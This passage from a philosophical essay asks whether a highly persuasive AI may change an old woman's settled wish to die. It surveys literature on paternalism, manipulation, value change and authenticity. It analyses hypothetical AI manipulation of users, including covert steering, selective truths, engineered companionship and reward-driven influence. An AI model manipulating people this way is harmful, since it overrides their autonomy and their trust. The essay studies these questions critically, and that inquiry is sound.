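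Claire's father, Peter, intrudes by giving her his statistics before she has had time to look for her own evidence. The woman who wishes to die finished deliberating long ago, so the AI would be reopening a question she had closed. That is an intrusion if she has only asked for help putting her affairs in order, but not if she has asked what the AI thinks. Claire can at least put the statistics away and decide next month, but once the superpersuader has begun, the woman has no practical way to set its arguments aside.

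Tsai's later chapter, *Paternalism and Intimate Relationships*, argues that the same advice can be caring from a close friend and intrusive from an acquaintance. Close friends have made themselves vulnerable to each other, and they guide each other over the years, so neither becomes the other's ward. An AI might know the woman better than any friend does, but Tsai thinks superior knowledge is only part of what entitles friends to interfere. The woman could hardly guide the AI in return.

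Tsai thinks that people dealing with institutions usually mind the insult less than losing control over things they care about. If the AI is more like an institution than a friend, its tact would address the insult, which is the lesser complaint.

### Replies to Tsai

Bondy (2024), in *Can Rational Persuasion Be Epistemically Paternalistic?*, replies that Tsai's central case falls short of the ideal of rational persuasion. If so, Peter's behavior is not evidence against ideal rational persuasion. This does not defend Peter, though, and it would defend the AI only if the AI met the ideal. Bondy also argues that if rational persuasion is ever paternalistic, it is epistemically paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's inquiry to improve her understanding. This suggests a way to tell whether an AI aimed to improve the woman's understanding or to keep her alive. If she understood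 her situation and still chose to die, an AI with the first aim would have succeeded and one with the second would have failed.

*Rational Persuasion, Paternalism, and Respect* (2017), another reply to Tsai, accepts his conclusion but explains it differently. On this account, objectionable persuasion is wrong because it goes against the person's will, not because it undermines the value of her life. The test is whether she wants to hear the argument. Even a distrustful AI does her no wrong by arguing if she enjoys a fight and has asked for one, but even a very tactful AI wrongs her if it continues after she has told it to stop. This seems a better guide than Tsai's conditions, because she knows what she has asked for and can only guess at the AI's motives. But the test is safe only if the AI has not also produced her wish to listen.

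Galley answers Tsai condition by condition. People offer reasons only when they suspect that the other person has missed something, so all persuasion involves a little distrust. Peter could have thought that Claire had overlooked one useful article, offered it tentatively, and let her try to persuade him too. Others could check whether an AI is willing to be persuaded. If it talked with thousands of people who had settled wishes and never accepted that any of those wishes made sense, it was probably never open to their reasons.

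Galley also holds that keeping quiet can be disrespectful. He imagines David, a professor on his way to lecture about vaccine misinformation, who meets Rebecca, a pregnant waitress. She believes the government has falsified the science and plans to refuse all vaccines for her child. David has the evidence ready but says nothing because he thinks she is incapable of weighing it. Galley calls this paternalistic because David substitutes his judgment of her abilities for her own and treats her as someone to manage.

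People who favor honoring the wish should take this seriously. An AI that said nothing because it assumed that people who want to die can't be reasoned with would treat the woman as David treats Rebecca. She might also take its silence as agreement that she would be better off dead. But a superpersuader holds back because it expects to persuade her, which is almost the opposite reason. Galley does not object to people who keep quiet for reasons unrelated to distrust.

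Holding back to protect her can still turn into distrust. If the AI withholds its arguments because it thinks she is too weak to withstand them, it has again decided for her what she can handle. Cholbi counts withholding information for someone's own benefit as a form of paternalism. The obvious way to avoid this is to ask her whether she wants to hear the arguments.

### Arguing, delaying and altering mood

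Cholbi provides a way to compare arguing with the woman and changing how she feels. He divides the ability to act on reasons into three powers and illustrates them with a recovered alcoholic who doesn't want her adult son to drink. The last column of the table extends his scheme to the woman.

| Power | How the mother overrides it | A parallel in the woman's case |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition: seeing an option as worth considering at all | She keeps him from ever learning that alcohol has any appeal | Altering her mood without consent, so that dying no longer seems worth considering |
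| Discrimination: choosing among the options | She exaggerates the dangers of drinking | Exaggerating how good the next century will be |
| Satisfaction: carrying out the choice | He has decided not to drink, and she conceals a heavy drinker's invitation | Making her wait before she can act |

Cholbi thinks it is worst to override a person's recognition of her options and least bad to override satisfaction, her pursuit of what she has chosen. Controlling which options she sees also controls what she can choose and what she will then try to do. It also shows the deepest mistrust. A mother who keeps her son from considering drinking at all trusts him less than one who exaggerates the risks but still lets him consider it.

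On this ranking, making the woman wait is the mildest form of paternalism in the table, and altering her mood without consent is the most serious. Arguing openly with her, using true reasons, usually isn't paternalistic because it engages her judgment, though Cholbi agrees with Tsai that bad timing or pressure can make it so. Treating her mood with her consent wouldn't be paternalistic either, since the judgment behind the treatment would be her own.

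The table simplifies the ranking. A drug might improve the woman's mood but leave her as able as before to consider dying, so it would not have removed that option. Low mood might also have been keeping her from seeing reasons to live. And Cholbi compares acts only as paternalism, not by how bad they are overall. He notes that tying someone to a chair to keep her from a dessert may be worse overall than lying to her about how it tastes, even though the lie interferes with a more fundamental power. Similarly, locking the woman up for a century could be worse than a small deception.

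Cholbi allows that a large enough benefit can justify paternalism, and centuries of healthy life are about as large a benefit as anyone could offer. Someone could therefore accept his whole account and still override her. He does require paternalists to interfere with the least fundamental power that will achieve their aim, so they should try delay before altering her mood. But if they aim to keep her alive and she never changes her mind, delay will eventually fail, and his ranking of powers will no longer rule out altering her mood.

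A stronger defense of her wish is Cholbi's answer to why we should defer to someone whose reasoning really is faulty. He says that respect means honoring the boundaries between people, even though nobody reasons perfectly. Respecting the woman's aims means supposing that she has adequate reasons for them, including reasons that move her more than they move us. A paternalist can accept this and still believe that 500 years of life outweigh it. Defenders of honoring her wish can answer, as Feinberg did, that years she would welcome only after changing her mind give nobody the right to overrule her now.

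### One conversation that she can decline

The AI could ask the woman whether she wants to hear its reasons. In *Asking before Arguing?*, Stevens and Casey examine when people should ask first. They worry that we have no direct control over our beliefs. Someone can run away from an operation she doesn't want, but once she has understood an argument, she can't simply decide that it won't affect her.

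Stevens and Casey don't think every argument needs permission. Someone who argues openly points to what they take to be a reason, which invites the listener to check it. And if all influence needed consent, people would need consent even to ask for consent, because asking already influences the listener by revealing that they have an argument. But Stevens and Casey would ask before making a "momentous" argument, one that could bring far-reaching change to a person's identity, worldview or central projects. They would normally stop if the listener said she didn't want to hear it. An argument about whether to go on living is as momentous as any, and checking a superpersuader's reasons would give the woman little protection.

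The AI could therefore tell her once that it hopes she will live, that it has reasons, and that she need not hear them. If she chooses to hear them, most of the objections to persuasion disappear. Marshall, in *Political Persuasion is Prima Facie Disrespectful*, distinguishes considerations that outweigh disrespect from those that remove it. Good consequences may justify lying to someone, but the liar still owes an apology. Fully informed, rational consent can mean there was no disrespect in the first place. Marshall is writing about political beliefs, but the distinction applies just as well to a belief that one's life is complete. The offer also answers Galley's complaint, because the AI has not treated her as beyond reasoning.

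The AI should tell a person who wishes to die that almost everyone who discusses the wish with it changes their mind, so that she can make an informed choice about whether to have the conversation. If she goes ahead, she has chosen to reopen the question. Declining isn't necessarily irrational, because people can have good reasons for not wanting to hear a good argument. Stevens and Casey give the example of someone who refuses to hear evidence of a partner's unfaithfulness because oppressive laws prevent her from leaving.

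An AI that declines to try to change the woman's mind can still make sure she has the information that capacity requires, such as what treatments exist and what her future health is likely to be. The law does not require her to hear the best possible case against her choice.

Repeated offers would undo all this. People wear a listener down by repeating their arguments, but a superpersuader would probably need only one conversation, so a limit of one does little to protect the woman once she has agreed to talk. She is protected by being able to refuse the conversation, and repeated offers weaken that protection even if the AI accepts every refusal politely. Suppose there is a 5 percent chance each week that she will agree, perhaps because she is tired or lonely. If the AI asks every week for a year, the chance that she agrees at least once is about 93 percent.

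So the AI has to keep respecting her refusal. It could return to the subject if she raised it, or if something important changed, such as a new treatment becoming available. Otherwise it should not bring the subject up again, and she might reasonably want to refuse such conversations in advance. The offer itself should be brief and plain, since a superpersuader could win her agreement by how it asked.

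The objections to persuasion don't rule out a single offer on these terms. But some people who declined it would have heard reasons that were good by their own standards, and would have lived for centuries and been glad of it. Those who favor honoring the wish have to accept that loss, on the ground that the risk belonged to the people who declined.

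## The case for judging the means: when care becomes manipulation

For people who judge the means, whether an AI may change the woman's wish to die depends mainly on how it would do so. Two 300-year-old women might both have a settled wish to die and end up wanting to live. The first asked an AI for its reasons, argued with it for months and gradually changed her mind. The second never raised the subject, but her AI covertly influenced her until the wish was gone. Both may be equally happy afterward, but on this view the AI wronged only the second.

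Someone who holds this view can agree that a wish to die is open to change and that a good result does not excuse every way of changing it. They then have to say which ways are acceptable. The usual answer is that the AI may persuade but not manipulate, but this rule is hard to apply because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is.

### Five theories of manipulation

Noggle (2021), in *Manipulation in Politics*, starts from the idea that manipulation gets people to do something they were not initially inclined to do. Good advice does that too, so a theory of manipulation has to explain how the two differ.

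Whether a message bypasses reason is one test for manipulation, but it seems to be an unreliable one. The clearest case of bypassing reason would be a message that flashes on a screen too quickly to notice. But in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) give the example of someone who mentions recent crashes to keep another person off a plane. The crashes really happened, and mentioning them works only if the listener thinks about them and draws a conclusion. They also point to graphic pictures of the dangers of smoking, which work on the viewer's feelings and add no new information but aren't obviously manipulative.

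A second theory treats manipulation as trickery, in which the manipulator tries to make someone believe, want or feel something that the manipulator thinks is a mistake. This fits the plane example well if the speaker wants the listener to be more frightened than the speaker thinks is reasonable. *Interpersonal Manipulation*, by the philosopher Michael Klenk, describes trickery as the most influential account but rejects it. One difficulty is that some manipulators have no view about what would be a mistake. Suppose an insurance company tests a thousand advertisements and runs whichever one sells the most policies. Nobody there has an opinion about how worried customers should be, so nobody is trying to make them worry too much. The advertisement may still be manipulative, and an AI whose training rewarded only results would be in much the same position as the company.

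Other philosophers say that manipulation is pressure that falls short of force. In one version of an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Irving lets his friend Tonya know that he will sulk or end the friendship unless she makes the choice he wants. He hasn't tricked her, but he does seem to be pressuring her. But a con artist who manipulates an old man out of his savings through flattery may not pressure him at all.

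The hidden-influence theory would count the con artist as a manipulator. Daniel Susser and colleagues, whose definition Carroll and colleagues cite, say that manipulation works covertly by exploiting weaknesses in how a person makes decisions. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, reply that guilt trips are manipulative even though they are often open. For example, a man whose mother sighs that she will be fine alone at Christmas may book the train home even though he knows she is trying to make him feel guilty.

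Klenk has argued elsewhere for an indifference theory, which holds that manipulators want a particular effect and don't care whether their method gives the other person good reasons. That covers the insurance company. It also seems to cover a defense lawyer who wants an acquittal and would use any lawful argument that worked. But it would be odd to say she had manipulated the jurors if her arguments happened to be sound and they knew what her job was.

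### Accounts written for AI

Carroll and colleagues do not choose between these theories. They set out four marks that a definition of manipulation by an AI might use:

- **Incentive:** changing the person would increase the system's reward in training.
- **Intent:** the system behaves as if it were reasoning or planning about how its actions serve some objective.
- **Covertness:** the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
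- **Harm:** the person ends up worse off than they would otherwise have been.

An AI can have an incentive to keep the woman alive even if nobody planned it. If a developer rewards the AI for every year that a user stays active, keeping her alive increases the reward. But an AI may never act on an incentive, and a badly trained one could manipulate someone by accident.

Carroll and colleagues use "intent" in a sense that doesn't require the AI to have a mind. One test they describe is whether a system would change its approach if its actions had different effects. Testers could simulate a user who doesn't care about her great-grandchildren. If the AI stops mentioning them and finds a subject that does move her, it is probably choosing what to say for its effect on her. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that an AI's intention could also be derived from its designer's, or that foreseeable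 harm could be enough, as it is in negligence. A company could then be at fault if its AI talked people out of dying by methods the company never chose, as long as the company should have foreseen the harm.

Influence can be more or less covert. The woman may know that an AI's goal is to keep her alive but not know how it chooses its words. Carroll and colleagues doubt that there is a general answer to how much someone must know before influence stops being covert. Asking people whether an AI has influenced them is unreliable, partly because the question can prompt them to say yes.

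Harm is the hardest thing to judge here. To decide whether an AI has harmed the woman, we have to compare her life with the death that would have followed if the AI had done nothing. Someone who thinks her death would have been a great loss can say that no method of preventing it left her worse off, while someone who would honor her wish can say that the AI took away what she had chosen. The comparison therefore depends on whether her wish should have been honored, which is the question in dispute.

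El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, avoid some of this difficulty by separating harm in the process of persuasion from harm in its outcome. They contrast rational persuasion with manipulation, which in their account exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to damage people's decision-making. Manipulation harms people's autonomy even if the outcome is good. Rational persuasion doesn't, but it can still lead to harm, as when someone follows good advice about feeding a child without knowing that the child is allergic to one of the ingredients.

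Real conversations often mix rational persuasion with manipulation. A fitness coach may cite solid evidence about exercise and also shame a client about his body.

El-Sayed and colleagues also say that arguments in terms the listener can't understand are not rational persuasion, however logical they are. A superpersuader's best argument might be true but too intricate for the woman to check. If she accepted it anyway, she would not have been persuaded by its reasoning. El-Sayed and colleagues also warn that long conversations allow an AI to shift someone's views in steps too small to notice. An AI that had centuries to persuade her could make each step very small.

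### When every statement is true

In *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, Breakey (2023) imagines Anna, who is firmly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows some facts about fetal development that would probably make Bob wary of her position, but she thinks he would be wrong to react that way, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does tell him is accurate and relevant.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives five conditions for it:

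1. The persuader is trying to convince someone of a claim.
2. She believes that the claim is true and justified.
3. She knows of accurate information that he might count against it.
4. She deliberately leaves this information out because it could mislead him.
5. He has no compelling reason to expect her to do so.

In Breakey's view, Anna wrongs Bob because he never agreed to a discussion on those terms, because she bypasses his reasoning, and because she takes over a judgment that was his to make. Her method also fails Breakey's "sunlight test", since it would stop working if Bob knew about it. Her case is awkward for the indifference theory too, because she cares a great deal about whether Bob's reasons are good.

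Suppose an AI knows that a third of the people who put off dying at age 300 still want to die at 400. It thinks this figure has little bearing on the woman, whose reasons differ from theirs, and worries that she would give it too much weight. If it leaves the figure out, it does to her what Anna did to Bob. She might also come across the figure at 350 and start to doubt everything else the AI told her.

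Breakey allows ordinary advocacy. A persuader may put her strongest points first, and she may leave something out when time is short, but not in a long discussion. An AI that talked to the woman every day for a year could hardly claim it lacked time. Customers expect a salesperson to present one side. Doctors are a harder case because a patient may expect both a recommendation and all the information relevant to informed consent. An AI that looked after the woman's health would be in the doctor's position, unless it told her at the start that it would argue only for living.

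A standard definition of rational persuasion does not clearly rule out what Anna did. *Sophistry on steroids?* (McKenna, 2025), a paper on the ethics of persuasive AI, quotes the definition from Thomas Mitchell and Thomas Douglas's *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online* (2024). It says that one person rationally persuades another of something by getting them to accept it only by giving them reasons. The other person must accept it because they recognize some of those reasons, and the persuader must intend all of this. Anna seems to meet every condition, even though she held facts back. So influence can count as rational persuasion and still be wrongful, as Mitchell and Douglas's title suggests. Treating the withholding of facts as something Anna did in addition to giving reasons would exclude her case, but it would also exclude nearly all rational persuasion, because everyone who argues leaves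 something out.

Giving someone a complete set of reasons can still be disrespectful. Marshall, writing about politics, argues that people keep some beliefs largely for personal reasons, such as belonging to a group, while also taking pride in having reasoned their way to them. Suppose the woman's belief that her life is complete helps her stay loyal to a husband who died two centuries ago. The AI could respond in three ways, each open to objection even if everything it says is accurate. It could ignore her loyalty and argue only about the merits of living, which would be insensitive. It could tell her that she holds the belief because of him, which would be uncivil. Or it could quietly offer her another way to feel close to him and wait for the belief to fade, which on Marshall's account would be manipulative.

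### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna doubts that AI will ever be much better than humans at changing minds, because persuasion is difficult and people watch for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy. The studies he draws on mostly tested GPT-3, GPT-4 and Claude 3, which newer systems have long since surpassed. *The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI*, by contrast, predicts that AI will become far more persuasive than people within our lifetimes.

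McKenna worries most about who controls the supply of arguments. Nobody can think of every argument alone, so people rely on others to circulate good ones. He compares an AI persuader to a sophist, someone who will argue for any conclusion on request, and points out that only a few companies can afford to build such systems. With them, those companies could produce more arguments than any human writer could.

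Suppose three companies' AIs handled nearly every conversation about death, and all of them favored living. Even if each conversation were honest, people would rarely hear the best case for considering a life finished. The woman's AI would not have manipulated her, but somebody else would have narrowed the arguments she could choose from, and we would miss this if we judged the means one conversation at a time.

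McKenna also expects people to disagree about whether any particular use of persuasive AI is fair, because they disagree about what is true. An AI's case for living may seem balanced to someone who thinks nobody healthy should choose death, but slanted to someone who would honor the woman's wish. If so, we may not be able to judge the means without also judging the wish.

*The Epistemic Costs of Super-Persuasive AI* raises the worry that if highly persuasive AI arguments are common and not reliably true, people have less reason to trust beliefs they reached through argument. The woman would then have grounds to doubt her change of mind even if all the reasons behind it were good.

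### Changes of value that a person steers

A wish that took ten years to form may also take years to fade, so it helps to judge the whole process as well as each act within it. In *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, a series of posts about AI and changes in human values, the researcher Nora Ammann calls a change legitimate or illegitimate according to how it came about, whatever the new value is. One reason to judge the process separately from the new value is that when people's values change, so do the standards by which they would judge the change.

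Ammann contrasts two people who come to love jazz. Daniel falls asleep at a concert but suspects he is missing something, so he spends several weeks listening closely and going to more concerts until he enjoys them. Elsa joins a cult that venerates jazz and uses psychological techniques and drugs to make its members love it. Of the two changes, only Daniel's seems fine. For Ammann, the main difference is how far each person determined the process and could slow, stop or redirect it. She also describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz after a company's recommendation system keeps suggesting videos about it. Finley's case falls in between, because the company's interests shaped what Finley saw, but Finley was much freer to stop than Elsa.

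The woman would be like Daniel if she suspected there was more to want from life and asked the AI to help her find it. If the AI worked on her without being asked, she would be closer to Finley. If it also used drugs without her consent, she would be closer to Elsa.

Being free to stop protects the woman less from a superpersuader than it protected Daniel, who could have quit while the concerts still bored him. If the AI's first conversation makes her eager for a second, she may never want to stop, even though she can at any point.

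Ammann's test may also rule out some good changes. Suppose a treatment for low mood had to run for a month once it began, and the woman would approve of it before and after. Her inability to stop it halfway would count against it, though her decision to start would count in its favor. A defender of the test could accept losing a few good changes to prevent many bad ones.

Ammann holds that preventing a legitimate change is wrong too. A society that arbitrarily stopped people from developing new values would deny them a large part of their freedom to shape their own lives. People have also often been mistaken about what matters, so they need room to revise their views. She worries that an AI that serves a fixed list of values will become very good at ignoring everything else. For example, an assistant that suggests hobbies based on what its user already likes may make him less likely to discover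 a different kind of life.

This has an uncomfortable implication for an AI that keeps anyone from ever coming to wish for death. Suppose a man of 280 begins to wonder whether he has done everything he set out to do. Whenever he does, the AI arranges for an old friend to call or finds him a new project. He never forms a wish to die, so nobody has to override one, and nobody has reason to assess his capacity or ask whether he wants to hear arguments. If he would have reached the wish through his own reflection, the AI has blocked a legitimate change. It may also have kept him from other decisions that start with the same thoughts, such as leaving his work or making peace with his brother.

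Some ways of preventing such wishes are acceptable. Treating depression early and making sure that old people have company would prevent many of them, and hardly anyone would object. This help deals with troubles that people want to be rid of anyway, and it leaves them free to think about death. The objection applies when an AI responds directly to the man's thoughts about death, whether or not he is lonely or ill.

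Ammann's test also applies to how a wish to die began. If a cult or a chatbot manipulated someone into wanting to die, that wish would be no more legitimate than Elsa's love of jazz.

### Putting limits on the change

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, also start from the idea that AI inevitably shapes what people want. They propose five limits that engineers might eventually build into a system:

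- It should not create lasting conflict between a person's immediate wants, goals, identity and values.
- The person should approve of what happened when they look back on it.
- The system should not move the person's preferences too far from where they would otherwise have gone.
- It should not increase the factual errors on which those preferences rest.
- The less certain it is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

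The last limit resembles Ammann's concern with leaving people room to revise their values. It could support asking the woman to wait, since death ends all her options, but it also counts against removing her option to die. Unlike Ammann's test, none of the five limits requires that she directed the change or even knew about it. A gradual, covert change could satisfy all five if it was small enough and she was glad of it afterward.

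The second limit is lopsided when the choice is between life and death. Kanwal and Tran judge approval by the preferences a person has at the end of the period. If the AI talks the woman into living, she can later approve or disapprove, but if she dies she will have no later preferences, so the test cannot show that honoring her wish was right.

Kanwal and Tran express the third limit mathematically. Let *d*ₜ be the distance in year *t* between the woman's preferences with the AI and what they would have been without it. The sum of these distances over the whole period must not exceed a budget *B*, and no single *d*ₜ may exceed a maximum *δ*:

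*d*₁ + *d*₂ + … + *d*ₙ ≤ *B*, and *d*ₜ ≤ *δ* in every year

Suppose we score her desire to live from 0 to 1, and that without the AI she would go on living with a score of 0. An AI that raised it to 1 for ten years would use 10 units of the budget. An AI that raised it by only 0.1 for 500 years would use 50. So a slight but lasting change would count as five times as much influence as a complete reversal that wore off after a decade. Kanwal and Tran intend the maximum *δ* to control how quickly an AI may change someone, but as written, it limits how far apart the two sets of preferences may be in any year, even if the AI took a century to separate them.

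Without the AI, the woman would have died, so there would soon be nothing to compare her with. Kanwal and Tran recognize that choosing the comparison is partly a moral decision. They say that comparing people with how they would have been without any intervention suits the aim of limiting manipulation, but works badly if their existing preferences come from something like addiction. They suggest that a human tutor might be a better standard in education. For the woman, the standard could be a good friend. The AI might then shift her views about as far as a friend who argued with her honestly would have, which would mean using much less than its full power.

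### Seven tactics compared

The table applies the five theories to seven ways of changing the woman's mind. "Yes" means the tactic is manipulative according to that theory. In each case, she knows she is talking to an AI that hopes she will live, and the AI sincerely believes living would be right for her.

| Tactic | Bypassing reason | Trickery | Pressure | Hidden influence | Indifference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
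| Full information, including the case for dying | No | No | No | No | No, if it would tell her the same whatever she chose |
| Selected truths | No | No, if it thinks the missing facts would mislead her | No | Yes | No, if it cares whether her reasons are good |
| Appeals to family | No | If it stirs more guilt than it thinks right | Yes | No | If it mentions them only because it works |
| Daily repetition | Yes | No | Yes | No | Yes |
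| Warm companionship | Partly | If the warmth is a pretense | If it hints that it might withdraw | If she doesn't know its purpose | If it befriends her only because it works |
| A vivid preview of future happiness | Partly | If the preview is rosier than it expects | No | No | If it doesn't care whether the preview is accurate |
| A lie | Disputed | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Giving the woman full information is the only approach that every theory accepts as non-manipulative, but the order in which the AI presents it can still influence her. The AI could reduce that influence by letting her choose what to hear first.

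The theories differ most over selected truths. Only the hidden-influence theory clearly condemns them, although Breakey would condemn them firmly. El-Sayed and colleagues put cherry-picking in the middle of three levels of risk, below deception and guilt appeals. Lying is marked as disputed in the first column because the woman may reason well from a falsehood. El-Sayed and colleagues say, however, that deception always bypasses a person's rational decision-making, which seems right if reasoning well includes having a fair chance at the truth.

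An AI can be open about its methods and still manipulate the woman. Her family's grief is a real reason, and hearing about it once may help her decide. But if the AI repeats an argument every day, by the hundredth time she is learning nothing and the AI is relying on her getting tired.

The vivid preview is harder to judge. It resembles pictures of what smoking does, except that it shows something good. A woman who can't imagine being happy at 400 may be missing something that statistics can't convey, and an accurate preview could supply it. But the AI would also have to show her the dull decades and how likely each kind of future is.

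Companionship differs from the other tactics because it can change her life as well as her opinion of it. If she was lonely and now has good company, she has a reason to live that she didn't have before. El-Sayed and colleagues still see some risk in rapport with an AI, because its warmth may suggest feelings it doesn't have. And if the AI would stop being kind to her once she made a final decision to die, it would be using its kindness as an inducement to live.

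Under the trickery and indifference theories, good motives can help determine whether an act is manipulation, so neither theory counts a sincere AI as manipulative for selecting its facts. Under the other three theories, an AI that means well can still manipulate, and its good motive can at most justify the manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues similarly treat manipulation as wrong in itself but accept that other moral considerations sometimes outweigh the wrong.

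Breakey would accept such a justification for rational manipulation only in rare cases that are both urgent and very serious. An acute crisis can be both. Most people would forgive a one-sided account of how much someone's family needs them if it kept that person safe overnight. The woman's decision is just as serious but much less urgent. She can wait a year, which leaves time to tell her everything.

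An AI's motives are also hard to know, so a practical test should not depend on them. One test that could work is Breakey's sunlight test, in which the AI would tell the woman which tactic it was using and use only tactics that could still work once she knew. Lies and selected truths would fail, but an accurate preview or a single appeal to her family would pass. Daily repetition might also pass, because people can wear someone down while telling her exactly what they are doing, so she would also need to be able to make the AI stop.

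## Which wish is the person's own, and whether lifting a mood reveals it or replaces it

If an AI changes the woman's mind, people will want to know what caused her wish to live, but her wish to die had a cause too. She lived for 290 years without wanting to die, and then something brought the wish on, perhaps a death or a slow loss of interest in her work. Anyone who questions the origins of only one of these wishes is assuming that the other is her own.

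The three positions first disagree on this question. Many people who would change the wish to die suspect that a low mood or a bad situation produced it, and that the person would be more themselves without it. People who would honor the wish think it is the person's own, and that a wish to live would come from the AI. People who judge the means used to change the wish want to know how each wish arose. Nobody needs to settle this before helping someone in an acute crisis, but there is time to ask when the wish has lasted ten years.

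### Four tests of whose desire it is

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) distinguishes first-order desires, which are desires to do something, from second-order desires, which are desires to have or be free of some other desire. Ahlin Marceta (2020), in *Resolved and unresolved bioethical authenticity problems*, gives the example of a woman who wants heroin but also has a higher-level wish for a long and healthy life. By this test, her craving is inauthentic because it conflicts with that wish. Frankfurt also described a willing addict, whose craving counts as his own by the same test because he is glad to have it.

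The woman's wish to die passes Frankfurt's test if she is content for it to guide what she does. It fails if she says she keeps wanting to die and wishes she didn't, and treating her would then mean taking her side against the wish. If the AI changes her mind and she becomes content to want to live, that wish also passes, even if the AI worked covertly, because the test concerns only how her desires fit together now. Both wishes could also fail, if she regrets wanting to die, accepts treatment, and then feels that her new wish to live betrays her dead husband.

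Critics also object that the higher-level desire needs approval from a still higher one, and so on without end. Frankfurt later tried to stop this regress by appealing to desires that a person holds wholeheartedly. That doesn't help much with a superpersuader, which could presumably also make her wholehearted about the desires it gave her.

John Christman's test considers how a person came to have a desire. In his 1991 version, a desire is her own if she did not resist the process that produced it, or would not have resisted if she had attended to it. She must also be able to reflect on the process rationally and without deceiving herself. In *The Politics of Persons* (2009), he asked instead whether she would feel alienated from the desire after reflecting on its history. Roughly, she would feel alienated if she experienced the desire as imposed on her and wanted to reject it.

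These versions can give different results. Ahlin Marceta retells an example about a boy whose mother beats him when he doesn't practice the piano. He comes to love playing but still condemns what she did. His love of the piano seems to fail the earlier version because he would have resisted the process that produced it. But it could pass the later one, since he need not feel that the love is alien to him. If the woman found out that an AI had covertly steered her into wanting to live, she might likewise be angry about the method but glad of the result.

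Her wish to die can also fail Christman's test. Suppose it took hold during a year when her AI companion, designed to match her mood, agreed with every gloomy remark she made. She might disown the wish once she learned about the design. If another AI then covertly steered her back to wanting to live, she might disown that wish too, and in that case neither wish would pass. If she had instead reasoned her way into wanting to die and an honest friend had argued her out of it, both wishes could pass.

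Alfred Mele's *Autonomous Agents* (1995) argues that whether a person holds a value autonomously depends partly on how she acquired it. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works extremely hard because of values she developed herself. Beth is just as able but cares about other things too. Their dean wants more work out of Beth, so he has brainwashers remove her competing values and install copies of Ann's. Beth reflects on her new devotion to philosophy and approves of it. The two are now alike in the relevant respects, but Mele thinks only Ann is autonomous with respect to those values. The brainwashing bypassed Beth's ability to control her own mental life, she did not arrange it, and she cannot shed the values it gave her.

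If the AI permanently altered the woman's mood without her consent, her resulting wish to live would probably fail Mele's test for the same reasons. If she had asked for the treatment, the wish would pass, because she would have arranged the change herself. Her wish to die usually passes the test too, since nobody implanted it. But if the problem with Beth's values is that they bypassed her judgment, a small stroke that left the woman indifferent to everything might undermine her wish as much as a brainwasher would. Open argument is hard to fault on this test, because a superpersuader that gives her reasons works through her judgment, even if it could have used the same skill to argue the other way.

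The fourth test concerns adaptive preferences, which people form when they come to want what their circumstances allow. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Elster faults such preferences because a causal process shapes them without the person's awareness. His objection doesn't apply to someone who knows that she can't have a thing and deliberately trains herself to stop wanting it.

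Martha Nussbaum applied the idea to injustice. *Women and Human Development* (2000) describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who stayed in an abusive marriage for years. She found the abuse painful but thought it was something women had to put up with. Kanwal and Tran also cite work on how unequal power shapes what people want in areas such as care, risk and obedience.

Wand and colleagues describe Mrs. C, an Australian woman in chronic pain who spoke of herself only as a help or a hindrance to her husband. She did not seem to think she deserved care. Wand and colleagues add that ageism may have affected her doctors, who at first treated her pain less aggressively than they could have. If everyone around an old person expects little for her, she may come to share that view.

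The 300-year-old woman might believe that the old should make room because her society has told her so for a century, which would be a reason to doubt her wish to die. But if her society never lets anyone die, she might form an adaptive preference for life, wanting it because she has no alternative, and that would be a reason to doubt her wish to live. Both wishes could be her own if she had good company, good treatment and real permission to die, but it's possible that neither would be if her society pressed her first one way and then the other.

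Besides the history of a preference, Nussbaum considered a list of things that every person should be able to do, starting with living a human life of normal length. The woman has already lived more than three times that long. Nussbaum also wanted people to decide for themselves whether to use the abilities she protected, so someone with plenty of food may still choose to fast. Her theory would support giving the woman every chance of a good life, but it offers little support for making her take it.

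### Who may say that a wish isn't hers

A desire can be inauthentic without anybody else being in a position to say so. Ahlin Marceta therefore looks for what would justify one person in judging that another's desire is not her own. His theory applies only to people whose medical condition may influence their decisions so that they hurt themselves or others. Two factors then matter, and both come in degrees:

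- **Deviation:** the desire does not cohere with how the person's identity has developed and with how she sustains it now.
- **Alien causes:** the desire comes from causes that are not normal for her, given her physical and mental makeup.

His clearest case is a 40-year-old man who suddenly developed sexual urges that he had never had and did not want. The urges disappeared when surgeons removed a brain tumor and returned when the tumor grew back. By contrast, Anna, a hypothetical ballet dancer who has given up almost everything for dancing, refuses minor surgery that would save her leg. Her refusal conflicts with everything anyone knows about her, but her doctor isn't justified in calling it inauthentic because nobody knows of an alien cause.

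The woman is more like Anna. Her wish to die departs from 290 years of wanting to live, but she has no diagnosis and nobody has found a cause alien to her. Even the size of the departure is hard to measure, because the ten years she has wanted to die are about 3 percent of her life but would be a third of a 30-year-old's. If departing from earlier wishes were enough to disqualify a wish, very old people could hardly ever change their minds, and her wish would stop being disqualified once she had kept it for another few centuries.

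### Whether treatment uncovers a self or makes one

Low mood is the most likely hidden cause of a wish to die, since a person can be low for years without meeting the criteria for depression. On one view, low mood hides who she is, and lifting it reveals her real wishes. On the opposing view, she has become someone who is tired of life, and treatment would replace her with a more cheerful person. There is support for both views among people who have had such treatment.

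The psychiatrist Peter Kramer described a patient he called Tess, who had been abused as a child and suffered from depression and suicidal thoughts. After other treatments failed, he prescribed Prozac, and her work and friendships improved markedly. She stopped taking it after nine months and stayed well at first, but about eight months later she told him she was slipping and said, "I'm not myself."

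Ahlin Marceta considers two explanations. The drug may have brought back the person Tess was before the abuse, but this assumes that some part of her had stayed the same throughout. Or she may have confused the person she was with the person she wanted to be. In that case, informed and competent people can be wrong about who they are, which is a difficulty for any theory that relies on their own endorsement.

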